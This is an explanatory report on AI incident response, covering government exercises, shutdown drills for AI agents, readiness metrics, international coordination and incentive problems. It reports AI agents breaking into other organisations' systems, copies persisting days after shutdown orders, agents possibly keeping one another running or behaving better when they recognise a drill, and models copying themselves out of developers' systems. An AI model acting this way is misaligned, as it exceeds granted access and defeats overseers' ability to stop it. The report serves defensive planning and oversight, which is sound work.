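CISA held its first exercise on AI incidents in June 2024. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* reports that more than 50 AI experts from government and industry met for four hours at a Microsoft building in Virginia to practise responding to a cyberattack involving an AI system. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with private companies for planning and operations, organised the exercise, mainly to find opportunities to share information and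 to assess the participants' response procedures.

The scenario covered threats to an AI system, to other systems it enabled or created, and to information stored on any of them. That scope includes a stolen or sabotaged model but doesn't clearly cover a case like July's, so a new exercise should start with an AI agent as the intruder.

CISA planned a second exercise to test a draft playbook with AI companies and with infrastructure organisations that already used AI. According to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, CISA has now held both exercises, with international participants as well. It published the playbook in January 2025 as a voluntary guide to sharing information about AI security incidents. CISA doesn't seem to have published how long decisions took or which steps failed, so outsiders can't tell whether the second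 group did better than the first.

Lucas, in *Thoughts*, praises the first exercise and wants more of them, but thinks "information sharing" is too broad a problem to solve as a whole. He would rather ask what information each party lacks and what would persuade others to provide it. What happened in July supports this view, because Hugging Face needed someone to recognise a machine name, a much more specific need than better cooperation.

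In-Q-Tel runs a shorter exercise, a 60-minute role play about a fictional AI system. In one scenario, participants must decide what to do when a data scientist discovers bias in a deepfake detection tool that officials are using to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences. The exercise's biggest advantage may be that it is short enough for senior leaders to attend. Brennen describes the format but doesn't report the number of participants or any results, so there is no public evidence of how much people learn from it.

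### Drills that stop real agents

A stand-down drill tests whether an organisation can shut down its AI agents. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes that an organisation tell its agents to stop, then check that they have ceased all activity and can no longer use its systems. The drill has to include agents working as a team, because agents that stop when tested alone may keep each other's work going. The article is aimed mainly at buyers in defence and critical infrastructure and reports no drill results.

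Its recommendation to give agents no access until the organisation is sure they will obey is too demanding, because no drill can provide certainty. An agent might also recognise the drill and behave better than usual. The more useful test is whether the organisation can remove an agent's access when the agent doesn't obey. A drill could proceed like this:

1. Start a group of agents on a harmless task in an isolated copy of the real environment.
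2. Order them to stop without warning the staff on duty.
3. After a few minutes, cut their credentials and network access, whether or not they have obeyed.
4. Check host and network records that the agents can't alter for remaining activity.
5. Wait a day and check again for scheduled programs, restarted agents and unused keys.

Responders need a way to stop large groups of agents without stopping each one individually. If each of 700 agents independently had a 99% chance of stopping, the chance that all of them stopped would be 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 0.09%. For a 95% chance of stopping them all, each agent could fail only about once in 14,000 attempts. No organisation is likely to demonstrate such a low failure rate in drills. It is more practical to cut something all the agents need, such as a shared network connection, and test that repeatedly.

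### Measures of readiness

Agencies and developers could report a few simple time measurements from drills and real incidents. The last column shows what is publicly known about OpenAI's response in July.

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | OpenAI, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a decision-maker | First alert | Someone with authority to stop the work has the main facts | Not published |
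| Time to first restriction | First alert | Staff stop a run or cut a connection | 5 hours 34 minutes on 19 July |
| Time to confirmed stop | First alert | Independent records show no running copy | At least 10 days: staff found the last known copy on 29 July |
| Time to warn a victim | Operator learns of the harm | The victim's responders have usable details | Within about a day for Hugging Face |
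| Time to usable evidence | Investigators' first request | They have records of at least 90% of the activity | By METR's third visit |

Time to confirmed stop is the most important measure and the easiest to misreport. A company could record the stop as the moment it sent the shutdown command, or when its dashboard showed no activity. An outside auditor should therefore choose which records are used to confirm the stop. Companies should also report how much harmless work they interrupted, since staff could get very short times by switching everything off at every alarm.

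Average response times can hide serious delays. If nine calls reach a duty officer in five minutes and the tenth takes ten hours, the median is still five minutes. Organisations should publish their slowest response time as well as the median, and make some test calls at weekends and during holidays.

Such calls cost very little. If an agency made one unannounced call a week for a year and someone answered all 52 in time, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of such calls would fail. The agency could vary the scenario as well as the hour, because a duty officer who recognises the weekly test may answer faster than usual.

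### Coordination between countries

The United States and China have announced a channel for AI incidents. According to Axios, it was one result of the September 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, and the two sides planned another exchange by November. The channel could help stop a misunderstanding like the one Schneier imagined, in which a Chinese company's agents break into an American company. Its practical value is unknown because neither government seems to have published a test of it or named the office that would answer.

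Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, compares such arrangements to the hotline between Moscow and Washington that followed the Cuban missile crisis. It recommends that governments also draft agreements in advance, because leaders have little time to negotiate in a crisis. Its best example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limits gases called hydrofluorocarbons. The United States had led the drafting of a text years before other countries were politically ready to accept it, which helped them agree faster.

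According to Chatham House, such a draft needs three things. Governments have to settle its scope, main duties and language beforehand. It has to come in separate parts, so that governments can choose the ones that fit the crisis and amend them later. Governments also have to be ready to enforce it through existing institutions. The UN or the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could prepare some emergency procedures without waiting for a treaty.

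The Kigali example is good evidence that a draft can speed up a treaty, but much weaker evidence that one would help in the first days of an emergency. Governments negotiated that amendment over months and years, whereas an AI agent may finish its attack in a weekend. A one-page notification would be more useful in the first hours than a draft treaty. It could contain the suspected model's hash, the machines and accounts involved, the relevant times, the help requested and the measures the sender has already taken. Engineers could act on it without seeing the model's weights, and governments could practise sending it every month.

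Chatham House also suggests cross-border teams of technical experts, like those the World Health Organization assembles for outbreaks. It thinks the international network of AI safety institutes would be the best host, starting with allies that already share intelligence. Such teams could help several governments agree on the cause of an incident, which would make it harder for one of them to blame a rival without evidence. A team of allies would be easier to organise than a global one, but it would still need a way to contact China when the model or the machines were there.

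Chatham House considers forums that work by consensus too slow for emergency response, and thinks binding global rules to prevent autonomous systems from escalating a crisis are decades away at best. Even a finished draft depends on political will during a crisis. A government may also hesitate to report an incident that reveals a weakness in its own security or in one of its leading companies. The parties could make reporting easier by agreeing that a notification is not an admission of fault. The EU's code already has this rule for developers' reports.

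## Why incident response is still immature

AI incident response is immature mainly in that few organisations have shown that their plans work, and responders often can't get the evidence those plans require. Plenty of guidance already exists. For the May workshop, Raunak and Cihon listed seven resources, including NIST's own handbook and guides from Japan AISI and In-Q-Tel, and asked participants whether these were sufficient.

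### What the workshop found

NIST published its account of the workshop in November as Internal Report 8621. Besides monitoring and containment, participants were concerned about who holds the evidence. According to ExecutiveGov, model providers, resellers, cloud companies and other vendors may control the technical records, the documentation and the means of repair. For example, a hospital might rent an agent from a reseller that uses another company's model on a third company's machines. If the hospital has a contract only with the reseller, it may have no right to logs from the other two companies.

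Participants therefore wanted contracts to include audit rights, notice of incidents and a commitment to supply evidence. They also discussed keeping detailed records of an organisation's models, data sources, agents, accounts and outside suppliers. These measures need no new technology, but a small customer may lack the bargaining power to get these contract terms from a large AI company.

NIST plans to:

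- set up a community of interest in which companies, officials and researchers exchange lessons
- convene a task group on what agents can do and how to monitor and contain them
- adapt SP 800-61 to AI
- examine whether its guides to logging and information sharing need to change
- develop common methods for tracing what an AI system did
- keep looking for new gaps through exercises and real incidents.

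MeriTalk notes that the road map sets no deadlines. NIST can work quickly, since it published the *Key Practices* with NSA and CISA only five months after the workshop. But that document is mainly about training and testing agents, so the hospital still lacks guidance for its situation.

### How 24 countries compare

In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), the Beijing-based World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries, including the United States, China, Britain, Brazil and India, on 22 indicators of how well they govern advanced AI. It graded each indicator from S, the highest, to D, and treated an S or an A as a sign of "relatively stable arrangements".

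To get an A for emergency response, a country needs an emergency plan that covers AI. It must also have handled a real AI incident or held an exercise since 2024. It also needs rules for coordination between agencies, a published review of an incident, or a record of restoring a system after one. An S requires a published incident review.

| Capacity | Countries with an S or A, out of 24 |
|---|---|
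| Monitoring AI risks | 16 |
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Responding to incidents and recovering | About 10 |
| Exchanging warnings and holding exercises with other countries | 7 |
| Reporting incidents and near-misses | 6 |
| Registering AI systems and auditing their activity | 6 |
| Controlling deployment, including suspending a system | 5 |

The assessment found that many more countries are prepared to watch for AI risks than to act on them, but it measured public, AI-specific preparation rather than ability. The assessors ignored general cybersecurity rules, so a country with an excellent cyber agency could still get a low grade. They also recorded a "No" whenever they found no evidence. Governments publish their standards but may keep emergency plans secret, so the assessment could exaggerate the gap between watching and acting.

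On the other hand, an A is not very hard to get. One exercise in more than two and a half years is enough, and no indicator measures how long a response takes. The low score for incident reporting is probably the most reliable, because a reporting channel that nobody can find is not much use, though victims may be able to use an ordinary cyber channel instead. The data end on 31 August 2026, so they leave out the *Key Practices*.

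### Who pays for preparation

Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, blames incentives. A company that prepares for emergencies pays for staff and spare capacity and may have to slow its development, while much of the benefit goes to others.

Suppose preparation costs one company 10 and is worth 3 to each of five companies, including the one that pays.

- Benefit to all five: 5 × 3 = 15, or 5 more than the cost
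- Result for the company that pays: 3 − 10 = −7

No company would prepare this way alone, although the group would be better off if one did. The problem remains even if all five companies can prepare. If they all did, each would receive 15 and pay 10, for a gain of 5. But a company that left the work to the other four would receive 12 and pay nothing. Each company therefore has a reason to drop out, and if they all do, none gains anything.

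They could also share the cost of a single preparation, in which case each would pay 2 and receive 3. This works only if companies can't refuse to pay, since a company that refused would still receive the 3. The example also leaves out everyone else who would benefit, such as Hugging Face and its users.

The theory fits OpenAI's conduct in July, when the only outsiders it is known to have warned promptly were the two companies whose help it needed.

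A weak incentive to protect others doesn't fully explain why companies neglect preparations that mainly protect themselves. Most organisations in the Kiteworks survey had no tested way to shut down an active agent. A business whose agent is deleting its files would get most of the benefit from an off switch, so something else must be holding these businesses back.

### Why prevention gets more attention

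Mengesha also argues that AI companies' safety policies focus on preventing harm, by testing models and restricting their release, and neglect what happens when prevention fails. He thinks even 99% reliable prevention is unlikely to be enough. If a developer faced 100 independent dangerous situations a year and stopped each with 99% probability, it would have a 63% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

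The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all define capability levels at which the companies must strengthen their safeguards. But Mengesha gives examples of emergencies for which the policies have no explicit trigger or response, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's systems but fails to improve itself. He also notes that one of Anthropic's proposals would let a developer lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capability level without them. This conditional rule is clear, but it loosens protection instead of preparing a response.

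The incentive argument alone can't explain this imbalance, because prevention also costs one company money and protects everyone. Mengesha gives several other reasons companies resist firm commitments. A company that keeps its intentions vague has more bargaining power with regulators and competitors. Writing precise triggers takes work, and a badly chosen one either causes false alarms or misses real harm. Someone also has to keep the indicators up to date, or they turn into occasional check-ins that give no warning.

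These costs are real, but companies have accepted similar ones for prevention. A more likely reason that response lags behind prevention is that tests and safeguards help a company sell its model, since customers and regulators ask about them before release. An emergency plan benefits the company only if something goes wrong. If that is correct, response would improve quickly once large customers asked for shutdown drill results before buying.

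Mengesha's evidence for the imbalance is his own review of policies and research, which did not measure funding or staffing. The review predates the July break-in and the pauses that followed.

### Exchanging response plans

Mengesha's remedy is a Scenario Response Registry, in which organisations tell one another in advance what they would do in an emergency. It would work like this:

1. An independent panel writes a set of scenarios, and a public authority maintains it.
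2. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file a plan for every relevant scenario. The plan gives the trigger, the action and the resources set aside for it.
3. The registry compares the plans, looks for gaps and overlaps, and suggests improvements.
4. Drills and real incidents lead to new scenarios.

For example, a developer might file a plan for the engineer on call to stop a test within 30 minutes if an agent gains administrator rights that nobody gave it, and to tell the owners which accounts and machines were affected. Hugging Face might have filed a plan to ask AI developers whether they recognised an intruder's machines. Anyone comparing the two plans would have seen that the developer had assigned nobody to receive such a question.

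Mengesha bases the idea on how other emergencies are handled. Under the International Health Regulations, countries must report certain health threats within a fixed time. Nuclear operators describe accidents on a common scale, so nobody has to argue about terms during a crisis. In the United States, a designated agency brings together the owners and operators in each critical sector. But AI incidents have much less clear boundaries than disease outbreaks or reactor accidents, and the older systems developed over decades.

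Exchanging plans doesn't solve the problem in the example above, because preparation would still cost the company 10 and bring it 3. The company could honestly file a plan to do very little. Exchanging plans helps when preparation is worthwhile only if others prepare too.

Suppose an emergency desk costs each of two companies 4, and is worth 6 to each if both have one but nothing otherwise. A company should build its desk only if it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance (4 ÷ 6) that the other will build one too. If it has no idea what the other company is planning, it might put the chance at 50% and decide not to build, though a credible plan from the other company could change its mind.

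Mengesha supports this reasoning with experiments on climate cooperation, in which players contributed much less when they didn't know the threshold for catastrophe. These experiments only partly support it, because a registry would show companies each other's plans but not how close they were to a disaster.

Mengesha suggests changing the incentives by rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. A reward worth more than 7 would persuade the company in the first example to prepare. Companies could also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their trigger was met. But someone would have to establish that the trigger had been met, and companies would have a financial reason to dispute it.

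He acknowledges several other weaknesses:

- The scenarios may be too narrow to include the next emergency, or too broad to help anyone prepare.
- Organisations may treat a filed plan as sufficient preparation.
- They may promise actions they have no ability or intention to carry out.
- Companies may push for easy scenarios, while officials may favour ones that expand their powers.
- Rival countries and companies may refuse to reveal their weaknesses.

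The plans are also risky to publish, because an intruder who read them would know which triggers to avoid. Mengesha would publish the scenarios but restrict access to the plans. This makes sense, but it prevents the public from checking whether the plans are any good.

He thinks a basic registry would need only scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular tabletop exercises, and could begin within one country or industry. This is simple enough to be worth trying. The first volunteers would probably be the organisations already best prepared, so the registry would need rewards or legal duties to reach the rest. It should also require real drills.

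### Other possible causes

A shortage of expertise is part of the problem. In an abstract in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services points out that recovery depends on machine-learning engineers who may never have worked on an incident response. The necessary knowledge can therefore be divided even within one company. Investigators from outside the developer also lack records, as METR did at OpenAI. Better contracts could give them access to these records, but people learn to work together mainly by practising.

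Money also matters, though it is probably not the whole explanation. The World Internet Conference found that high-income countries were better prepared overall, but that upper-middle-income countries had made progress in areas including monitoring and response.

Responders also have few well-documented incidents to learn from, although Sean McGregor's AI Incident Database has catalogued thousands of reports. Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University compared AI records with those in aviation and cybersecurity. According to her abstract, AI records often contain too little information about the system involved and rely on second-hand accounts of the failure. An engineer reading a press report that a chatbot gave dangerous advice won't learn which control failed or how long the response took.

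Turri recommends a federal database with mandatory disclosure and confidential ways to submit reports. Such reports are currently voluntary, according to The Vanguard USA. Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill in September to create a five-member board that would investigate major cyber incidents and emerging AI risks, ExecutiveGov reports. The board would have no regulatory powers, which might make companies more willing to talk to it.

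OpenAI's behaviour suggests that experience helps. It let the test continue in June, but paused work on its most capable models after another lapse in September. By then, however, it was also under intense public scrutiny, so concern for its reputation may have mattered as much as what it had learned.

Fear of blame can lead companies to write down and share less, because reporting a near-miss may damage a company's reputation, and a written trigger that it ignored could become evidence against it in court. But a company that has to pay for harm to others has a stronger reason to prepare. In the first example, a company liable for the other four companies' losses would gain all 15 by spending 10. The law could hold companies liable for damage while protecting near-miss reports from use in lawsuits.

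Unclear authority best explains the delay in June, when no rule required the on-call staff to stop the test. The problem is more widespread between organisations. The World Internet Conference found that only about a quarter of the countries it assessed had stable arrangements for dividing responsibility among developers, providers, users and regulators. More than half had stable arrangements for coordinating AI policy between agencies, so having a coordinating body doesn't settle who acts in an emergency.

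The fast turnover of models probably matters less, because the main measures missing at OpenAI in July, such as separate credentials for each agent and a complete list of running copies, would have been useful with any model. Models do change faster than guidance. About 13 years passed between the last two versions of SP 800-61 (Nelson), while Anthropic's four known incidents of 2026 involved four different models. Turnover is a bigger problem for detection, since Anthropic's transcript review would have caught Opus 4.7's attack but probably not the Mythos 5 incident.

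### Evidence that would separate the causes

Most of these causes would lead to a slow response, so another slow response wouldn't show which of them matters most, though more specific comparisons could.

| Possible cause | What to compare | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Others receive the benefits | How fast companies stop harm to themselves and how fast they warn outsiders | They are quick to protect themselves and slow to warn others |
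| Scarce expertise | A developer's team and an outside team working from the same records | The outside team takes much longer |
| Few usable cases | Companies' drills before and after they study a detailed incident report | Their times improve with no change in rules or rewards |
| Fear of blame | Near-miss reports before and after a protected channel opens | Reports increase while the number of alerts stays the same |
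| Unclear authority | The time from alert to decision and from decision to action | Most of the delay comes before the decision |
| Fast-changing models | The same drill before and after a model upgrade | A plan that worked with the old model fails with the new one |
| Focus on prevention | Companies with similar total safety budgets | Those that spend a larger share on response stop agents faster |

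Comparing delays before and after a decision would be the easiest to start with, because companies could record the times during their ordinary drills. The July record already suggests unclear authority, since OpenAI acted within hours once it recognised an emergency. But one company's experience can't show how common the problem is. Companies that agree to share their times may be better prepared than the rest, so auditors should collect some of the figures.

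### Is ordinary cyber response enough?

Some specialists think the gap is smaller than it appears. Saul describes AI incident response as "not a new discipline" but the same planning cycle with new equipment, new participants and new ways to fail. To do well, he argues, organisations will need to list their AI systems, find out which logs they need, and bring machine-learning engineers into exercises. CISA found that agents make attacks faster without changing the basic techniques, which supports his view.

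The *Key Practices* also build on ordinary methods. National Law Review notes that they refer throughout to NIST's general cybersecurity framework. If existing teams can handle most cases, a separate AI response body could duplicate their work, compete for the same scarce specialists and leave victims unsure whom to call.

Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity, an AI security company, takes a middle position. His abstract for the workshop rejects both the idea that existing plans are enough and the idea that responders should start again. He thinks the usual cycle still applies but breaks down in four places:

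- Signs of trouble may appear only in the model's reasoning.
- Responders have to contain an agent by limiting its permissions, because closing off part of a network may not stop it.
- Recovery has to produce evidence for the people who oversee the system, as well as a repair.
- Investigators can't reconstruct what happened unless someone recorded the necessary conditions before the incident.

The gaps that NIST's participants identified allow a rough test of these views.

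| Gap | What ordinary cyber response offers | What AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing why an agent acted | Logs of networks, machines and accounts | Records of the model's reasoning and changes in its behaviour |
| Containing an agent | Revoking credentials and permissions | Access to many tools and services at once |
| Reconstructing events | Copies of disks and logs | Saved models, and reruns that may give different results |
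| Getting evidence from vendors | Contract terms and audit rights | More companies that may hold part of the record |
| Knowing what is running | Lists of machines and software | Lists of models, agents and data sources |
| Handling harm without a security breach | Very little | Judging whether the system's output or action was wrong |

For containment, vendor contracts and lists of equipment, good security teams mostly need to do more of what they already do. Interpreting a model's reasoning and reconstructing its behaviour require people who understand models, but those people could join an existing team. Only harm without a security breach falls clearly outside ordinary cyber response. If a hospital's AI system recommends the wrong dose, there is no intruder to remove, and the security staff may be unable to tell that the dose is wrong.

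The table doesn't show how often each gap matters. The workshop's participants chose to attend, and several speakers came from companies that sell security or cloud services, so their views may reflect what they sell. In-Q-Tel found that few reported AI incidents involved an attacker, which suggests that many fall outside a cyber team's usual work. But many of the reported incidents may not have been emergencies.

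In July, ordinary methods worked well at Hugging Face. They worked less well at OpenAI, where responders knew how to repair the package server but misjudged what kind of problem they had.

That is a good reason to add AI specialists to existing response teams rather than build a second emergency service. A separate body would be more useful for harm that doesn't involve a breach, because it would duplicate little existing work. NIST's idea of covering such cases in a second part of SP 800-61 would fit this division. Both kinds of team could still share one emergency number, because the person who first notices the harm often won't know whether there has been a breach.
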